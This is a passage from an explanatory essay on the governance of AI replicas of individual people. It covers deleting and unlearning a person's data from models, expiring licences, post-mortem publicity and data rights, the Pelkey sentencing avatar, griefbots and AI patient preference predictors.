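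These orders are a useful precedent, because deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with most of what it had gained from them. But a customer cannot demand such an order. The FTC has to investigate and either show that the company broke the law or get the company to accept that it did. If Joan signed a fair contract and has changed her mind, the FTC has nothing to punish.

California comes closer to a personal right. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians can tell a business to delete information it collected from them, so they can argue that it must delete an adapter as well as letters. But the law mainly applies to businesses with large revenues or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, so a start-up with a few dozen teachers could be too small to be covered. Utah's Digital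 Choice Act imposes substantial portability duties, but only on social media services.

### Removing one person from shared weights

If the adapter contains only Joan's data, deleting her from the system mostly means deleting files. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) builds a system on this idea. All users share a frozen base model, and each user's personal data stays in a separate folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes, which contains a small adapter and some settings. When a user leaves, the operator deletes the folder and then checks that the system's answers match those of a version with no personalisation. This check can show that the running system no longer uses Joan's data, but it can't rule out that someone kept a backup.

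Suppose instead that the start-up saves money by training one adapter on 200 teachers. The sure way to remove one teacher is to train again on the other 199, as with the adapters that the Stanford team trained on many participants' answers. The start-up could reduce the work by dividing the teachers into ten groups of 20 and training a separate model for each group. It would then have to retrain only the model for that teacher's group. But it would have to plan for this from the beginning, and each model would learn from fewer people.

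Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data by adjusting its weights instead of retraining it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five unlearning methods on a model trained to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. Each method was meant to make the model forget some of these details. In one setting, the model produced nonsense when asked directly for the forgotten postcodes, but auditors who could inspect its internal scores recovered up to 97% of them.

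The auditors had full access to the model and knew the format of a postcode, so their task was easier than questioning a chatbot through a website. But a custodian also has full access, as does anyone who steals the file. Hu and colleagues used simple techniques and expect better ones to recover more. Their results concern short facts that a model had memorized, and it is less clear how they apply to someone's turns of phrase.

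*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, distinguishes several operations that companies could all describe as deletion. Deleting Joan's original letters leaves the passages in the retrieval store, and clearing the retrieval store leaves the adapter unchanged. If the start-up tells the model to refuse to answer as Joan, it has only suppressed the imitation, and someone can remove the instruction later. The start-up could also change the model's weights, but this may not work. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone is not enough to show that information has been removed from a whole system with memories, caches and later updates. For example, a scheduled backup could restore Joan's letters the week after the start-up certified that they were gone.

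### Copies that have already left

Recall is the weakest of the four acts. The GDPR provides a limited version by requiring an organisation that erases someone's data to tell everyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This rule covers the speech company and the second school, but not a stranger who downloaded a leaked adapter.

Someone can also use the twin's answers to train a copy of it. Heirloom's new adapters learned people's taste in films from an old model's answers, without seeing any of the original tags. A pupil could try the same with a few hundred saved replies from Joan's twin, which sends perhaps 2,000 a month. The copy would probably be poor, but the start-up would have no record of it.

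In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps with some of the worst uses of a leaked face model, but whoever has the model can keep using it, so the subject may have to report one image after another.

### Licences that run out

Joan can avoid many of these difficulties by granting only the yearly licence suggested earlier, because she can then leave by doing nothing. If she grants a permanent licence that she can revoke, she has to notice a problem, decide to act and possibly argue about whether she followed the procedure. A licence that expires therefore suits a busy or forgetful subject better, although the twin could be lost by accident if nobody sends her the renewal form.

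Under data protection law, Joan can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it has to be as easy as giving it. A company cannot make her give up that right. But a paid copyright licence for a fixed term normally binds her until the term ends, unless the contract lets her revoke it. She might therefore have the right to make the start-up stop processing her personal data while it still has a valid licence to copy her letters. A well-drafted contract would make the consent and the licence end together.

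Neither kind of exit automatically covers what the custodian has already made from the person's data. Under American copyright law, authors can end most grants of their copyright after 35 years, even if they signed a contract promising not to, but a film already made from a novel under the grant can stay in circulation on the old terms. If a contract for a twin worked the same way, Joan would get her letters back but the start-up would keep the adapter. The choirs' licence described earlier has the same gap, since it provides for recalling the recordings but not the models trained on them. The contract has to name the adapter, the voice model and anything else derived from her data, and require the custodian to delete them too.

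Other people lose something when a subject leaves. Pupils might be relying on Joan's twin in the week before an exam, and the school may have paid for three years. French law lets authors withdraw a published work after changing their minds, but they must first compensate the publisher. That is fair to publishers, but it can prevent authors without savings from using the right. If the school pays Joan $9,000 in advance for three years and she leaves after one, she might have to repay $6,000. Paying her $3,000 each September instead would let her leave at the end of any year without owing anything.

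The pupils need time more than money, so in an ordinary departure the twin could keep running until the end of term, with a notice on the chat window giving the closing date. If someone had tampered with it, Joan should be able to stop it at once and leave the school to explain. The school could then give pupils an ordinary chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone but can still help with titration, using whatever lesson notes the school owns. An investment adviser like Ruth Calder has less freedom to delete everything, because American rules require advisers to keep many records for five years. Her host could keep the conversations covered by those rules locked away for regulators and delete the rest of the twin.

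### Tests for a real exit right

*Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) identifies three obstacles to moving ordinary personal data: tools that are hard to use, services that do not work together, and companies that do not trust each other. For a twin, the base model and the copies are further obstacles. Before signing, Joan could check a custodian's promises against the following tests.

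1. Can she stop the twin today? She should have a control that works without the start-up's approval, including on a Sunday, and someone she trusts should have a second one.
2. Can somebody else run what she takes away? The export should contain everything in the escrow deposit described earlier, plus the source data in the form used for training. Once a year, an outside engineer could rebuild the twin from it and put the same 50 questions to both versions, with Joan judging the answers.
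3. Does deletion cover every part? The start-up should list each one, including suppliers' copies and backups, with a date by which it will be gone. It should also promise never to train Joan's data into weights that it shares among customers, since it may be unable to get the data out again.
4. Does the start-up know who else has a copy? It should keep a register of everyone who has received files, and each of them should have signed the same duty to delete.
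5. Can she afford to leave, and can she still leave after a bad day with a persuasive salesman? The right should survive a sale of the company, cost her no more than the unused part of a fee, and be impossible to sign away.
6. Will users find out in time? They should get a date and a way to save their own conversations, except when the twin is doing harm.
7. Does the start-up make sure that the person asking is Joan? Anyone who can impersonate her could export her twin or destroy it. A phone call is no longer a safe check, because the start-up itself holds a model that can make the call in her voice.

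## Who decides when the person has died or can no longer decide?

A right to leave helps only a subject who can use it. If Joan dies in February, her twin can go on answering pupils in March, and she can't object if the start-up changes the twin's instructions.

Her legal protection also shrinks when she dies. The GDPR covers only living people and leaves data about the dead to each country's own law (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025, *From bones to bytes*). In England and America, her family generally can't sue someone for defaming her after her death. A power of attorney, which lets someone else act for her, ends when she dies. An ordinary one ends earlier if she loses mental capacity, but a durable one (called a lasting power in England) continues until death. The copyright in her letters, however, normally lasts for 70 years after her death, and it passes to her heirs unless she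 leaves it to someone else in her will.

### Who could act for her

| Who | Source of their power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | The will | Winds up the estate and then stops, often within a year or two |
| Heirs | The will or inheritance law | May disagree, or profit from uses Joan would have disliked |
| Digital steward, a person she names for this job | Her will, a contract or a platform's settings | Few laws make a company obey one |
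| Trustee | A trust deed | Costs money and controls only what she put into the trust |
| Platform | Its own terms | Has little reason to switch off a twin that earns money |

Holly Herndon planned to leave her voice to a trusted group, which would have acted as a kind of steward. A steward is probably the best choice for Joan too, if the start-up's contract lets the steward suspend the twin rather than only ask the start-up to do it.

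### What estate law covers

Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model law that states can enact. It lets executors, trustees, court-appointed conservators and agents under a power of attorney manage a person's computer files, web domains and virtual currency. It restricts their access to emails, texts and social media accounts unless the owner consented, as a bill summary in Alabama Legislature's *HB14* (2016) explains. To find out what the owner wanted, a company looks in three places, in this order:

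1. The company's own online tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, if the user could change the setting at any time.
2. A will, trust, power of attorney or similar record.
3. The company's terms of service.

An online setting that a person chose and forgot can therefore override a will that a lawyer drafted years later. Both the setting and the will usually override the terms of service. Utah's version, reproduced in Utah LexGraph's *Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, makes an exception for a term that the user accepted by a separate, deliberate act.

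The Act suits an email account much better than a twin. Executors get no rights that the dead person lacked, so if Joan could not export the adapter, neither can her executor. The start-up may also regard the school, rather than Joan, as its user. Above all, the Act covers access to existing records, not whether someone who lawfully obtains Joan's emails may use them to generate new sentences in her name.

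The right of publicity comes closer to answering that question, because it controls the commercial use of a person's name and likeness. It lasts 70 years after death in California, 100 in Indiana, 40 in New York and 20 in Virginia. In Tennessee it lasts ten years, and then for as long as the heirs keep using the name or likeness commercially. English law has no general right of this kind.

California's older law dealt with merchandise and advertising and exempted films and other expressive works. *AB 1836* (2024) narrowed that exemption. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording now needs the rights holder's consent, or owes the greater of $10,000 and actual damages (Wolff, *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*). The law has exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries. It would not help Joan,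 because it covers realistic voices and images, not text, and only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it by their death.

In France, by contrast, the rules protect everyone and not just celebrities. Since 2016, people have been able to leave directions about storing, deleting or sharing their personal data after death, and to name someone to carry them out. Directions given to a particular company need specific consent, so accepting its general terms is not enough. If there are no directions, the heirs can close accounts and object to further use of the data, and a court settles any disagreement among them. If Joan lived in France, she could leave an instruction about her adapter that the start-up would have to follow, provided the adapter counts as her personal data.

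### Robin Williams's trust

Before he died in August 2014, the actor Robin Williams used a trust to restrict any use of his name and likeness for 25 years after his death. The trust, described in court papers that became public in 2015, passed the rights to a charitable foundation that his lawyers had set up. The restriction ends in 2039, but the rights last until 2084 under California law, so the foundation could license a replica during the 45 years in between.

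A trust like this binds the people who hold the rights and anyone who needs a licence from them, but it has less effect on strangers who use AI video generators. In October 2025, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. AB 1836 might support a claim against some of the people who make such videos, but the claim would probably belong to the foundation rather than to her.

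### The victim statement of Christopher Pelkey

Stacey Wales had no instructions to follow when she and her family made an AI avatar of her dead brother, Christopher Pelkey, from photographs and a YouTube video. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. The avatar was a face and voice reading a script that Wales wrote. It did not compose its own answers, so the case is evidence about who controls a dead person's likeness, not about how well a model can imitate someone.

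The judge watched the AI-generated video at the sentencing hearing in 2025, said "I loved that video" and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Wales told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that she had meant to sway him, but that he mentioned the video only once in about half an hour.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), the court accepted the genuine footage in the video but rejected the synthetic part. The synthetic part presented the sister's imagined statements as the victim's own, and telling the judge that the avatar was artificial did not fix this problem.

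Accounts differ on whether the avatar forgave the killer. Gault reports that it did, the judge spoke of its "obvious forgiveness", and the family's lawyer called it "a message of forgiveness" in NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*. But Wales told a Harvard panel on 27 October that she had stopped short of having the avatar forgive him because she didn't know whether her brother would have (O’Grady, 2026, *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). The accounts differ because the avatar declared a belief in forgiveness and in a God who forgives, but did not tell Horcasitas that he was forgiven, as the script widely quoted in newspapers in 2025 shows. Wales had chosen the words with care, but the judge still took them as forgiveness from the victim.

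She also wanted the longest possible sentence, but scrupulously kept that demand out of the avatar's script and put it in her own statement. Her brother, however, could not check how she had separated her views from his. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the panel, objected that a relative who writes the script has total control, and that "Nobody is ever completely predictable." Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School called the law on using a dead person's recordings "deeply unsettled", even for survivors who have inherited them.

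Wales expects to deliver the same script at the resentencing, reading it aloud herself if necessary. In that case, the judge would hear almost the same message from the person who wrote it.

### Bots of the dead

A bot that writes its own replies is harder to control than a script. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, explore what could go wrong through three invented companies:

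- MaNana builds imitations of dead grandmothers. Bianca uploads her grandmother's old messages and chooses the free version, which carries advertising. While she is making her grandmother's carbonara, the bot suggests ordering one from a delivery service. She can delete her account but not the bot.
- Paren't serves grieving children. A dying mother helps to train a bot for her eight-year-old son, and after her death it begins to describe meeting him in person.
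- Stay lets people prepare their own bots. Henry, who is dying, secretly pays for twenty years. His son ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting and asks the company to switch it off, but the company refuses because its contract was with Henry.

Joan's interests and her family's can conflict in the same way. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose mutual consent, from both the person imitated and each person meant to talk to the bot. They would also restrict these services to adults, require clear warnings about the risks, and have companies retire a bot respectfully on request or after a long period without use. Other scholars have proposed banning imitations of relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this is unworkable, partly because companies could not easily verify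 what the dead person had agreed to. They would have the company ask whoever uploads the data whether the person ever discussed how they wanted to be remembered. This question might make Bianca hesitate, but it would not stop someone determined to make the bot.

Evidence from real users is more mixed than these stories. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to an imitation of a dead person for at least a month. Most had lost a parent or grandparent. One participant had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and felt that the AI grandmother forgave her. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said. Others worried about becoming dependent, and some found that memories of the AI conversations had begun to blur with memories of the person.

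Users also left out family secrets and corrected replies that sounded wrong, and over time the imitation tended to lose the dead person's faults. These interviews show that bereaved users with editing rights can change how a bot portrays the person who died. They cannot show whether the bots helped people to grieve, because there was no comparison group and anyone who gave up within a month was excluded.

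Sharing a bot among several relatives causes trouble because one person's corrections can change it for the others. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, recommends separate versions for different users, with no information leaking between them. Otherwise a son could learn from the bot imitating his mother what his sister had told it in confidence.

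### When the subject is alive but cannot decide

The rules for incapacity should differ from those for death. If a stroke left Joan unable to decide, she would keep her data protection rights, but someone else would have to use them for her. She might recover, so her steward should pause the twin rather than delete it. She might also still have feelings about it. A woman with advanced dementia cannot assess a licence, but she can be frightened by her own voice coming out of a tablet. Her fear should be enough reason to stop the twin, even if she once agreed to it.

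Medical decisions are the most serious case. When patients cannot choose for themselves, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review of earlier studies found that relatives predicted patients' preferences correctly only 68% of the time. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people do not write an advance directive, a document that sets out their wishes beforehand.

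In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would use a survey of many people's choices about hypothetical treatments to estimate a patient's choice from facts such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as an average member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore suggested fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, interviews or other material, which would create an AI twin used only to predict the patient's treatment choices.

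The personalised patient preference predictor is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in April 2026 in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. A separate team, led by Georg Starke, had built a predictor with other machine-learning methods and reported accuracy of up to 70.6%, about the same as relatives achieve.

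Earp and colleagues hope for much higher accuracy and cite the Stanford twins' score of about 85%. But those twins gave the same answer as the person only about 69% of the time, which is close to the relatives' 68%. The two tests are not equivalent, since survey questions usually offer more options than a yes-or-no choice about treatment, but the 85% score is not evidence that a twin would predict a patient's choices better than a relative would.

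Critics have raised several other objections:

- The model might fall back on the commonest view in the base model's training data. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own data counts, and should test the result. The weak results that Peng and colleagues got from survey twins suggest that this will be difficult.
- People present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues would use interviews and records as well, and point out that people also say what sounds respectable when they fill in an advance directive.
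- Relatives may find it hard to argue with a number from a computer. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave humans responsible. This reply is not fully convincing, because a son who declines to see the prediction may still have to argue with a doctor who has seen it.
- Money might be better spent on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promotion have had little success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning influences decisions at the end of life.

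No one can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who never recovers. Researchers can test the model on people who are still competent, but those people are only imagining the illness. A patient's likely choice may also conflict with her deeper values. Someone with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might refuse a drip that would save her life. Earp and colleagues want the model to follow her deeper values rather than predict that refusal. Somebody then has to decide which of her refusals came only from fear, and that gives the people who build and run the model a lot of power.

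The least risky use is probably to have the model draft an advance directive while the patient is well, and have the patient correct it. Other ethicists suggested this use, and Earp and colleagues welcome it.

### Hospital, family or independent body

Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor can run on a local machine, so no technology company needs to hold it. A hospital is the obvious alternative, because it has the medical records and may need an answer at any hour. But it also pays for the bed or earns money from the treatment, and its doctors may already have a firm opinion about what to do. Relatives know the patient better, but they may stand to inherit or find it too hard to let the patient die. If they choose which emails go into the model, they can also influence its predictions.

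An independent body, run somewhat like an organ donor register, would have less at stake. The patient would build the model while competent and approve its answers to some test cases. The body would seal the model so that nobody could retrain it after the patient lost capacity. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so the body would put each question to the model in several standard wordings. It would give the results to the doctors and the family at the same time, along with the model's known error rate. This would cost more than keeping the model as a file on the hospital's computer, and a sealed model would not reflect any later change of mind unless the patient came back to update it.

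Joan's existing twin should not do this job. It learned from lesson notes and letters, but it would still give a fluent answer if asked about ventilators. Her contract should forbid asking it such questions.

### Three rules for one family

Suppose Joan has died and her children disagree about her twin. Helen cannot bear to hear about it and wants it deleted. Martin talks to it most evenings. The school would like to keep it until the exams in June. Six years ago, Joan signed a letter allowing the school to use the twin for chemistry, but she didn't mention her family in it.

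If the rule is to delete by default, the start-up wipes everything after, say, 90 days unless Joan clearly asked it not to. This protects the friends whose words are in her letters and people who never thought about the question, which is most people. Helen gets what she wants, but Martin loses the conversations permanently, and if the letter is too vague to count, the pupils lose their tutor in May. Because a mistaken deletion can't be undone, the rule should cover only the working twin, and the family should get the original letters and recordings back first.

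Following only written instructions protects Joan's own choice. She agreed to chemistry lessons but not to evening conversations with her son Martin, so the school may keep using her twin and he may not. This is hard on him and may not be what she would have wanted. The rule also needs a fallback for people who leave nothing in writing. Cunneen and colleagues recommend advance data directives, with data trustees to carry them out, which would help if people used these directives more than they use medical ones. A good directive would name the permitted uses, the people who may talk to the twin, someone who can suspend it and a date when it ends. Henry's twenty-year subscription followed his instructions exactly and made his children miserable, so a directive should not be able to force anyone to listen.

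Letting the heirs decide protects the people who have to live with the result, and they can respond to things Joan did not foresee, such as a new base model that makes her sound like someone else. But Helen and Martin have one vote each and disagree. Helen can end the model if continuing requires both votes, while Martin can keep it running if deletion requires both, so whoever wrote the voting rule has already decided the outcome. Letting the heirs decide harms Joan most, because they could agree to things she would have hated. If the school pays $3,000 a year and a tutoring company offers $30,000, even Helen might reconsider deleting the model.

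The rules work better together. Joan's instructions would set the limits, and her heirs could narrow them but not widen them. The start-up would pause the twin at her death, restart it only for uses she had allowed, and delete it on a fixed date. The school would have its tutor back before the exams, and the twin would never contact Helen. Martin would still lose his evenings with the twin. He could build another on his laptop from his own copies of his mother's letters, and no rule for custodians could prevent that. Joan could have spared her children some of this trouble by adding two sentences about them to the letter and telling them both what it said.
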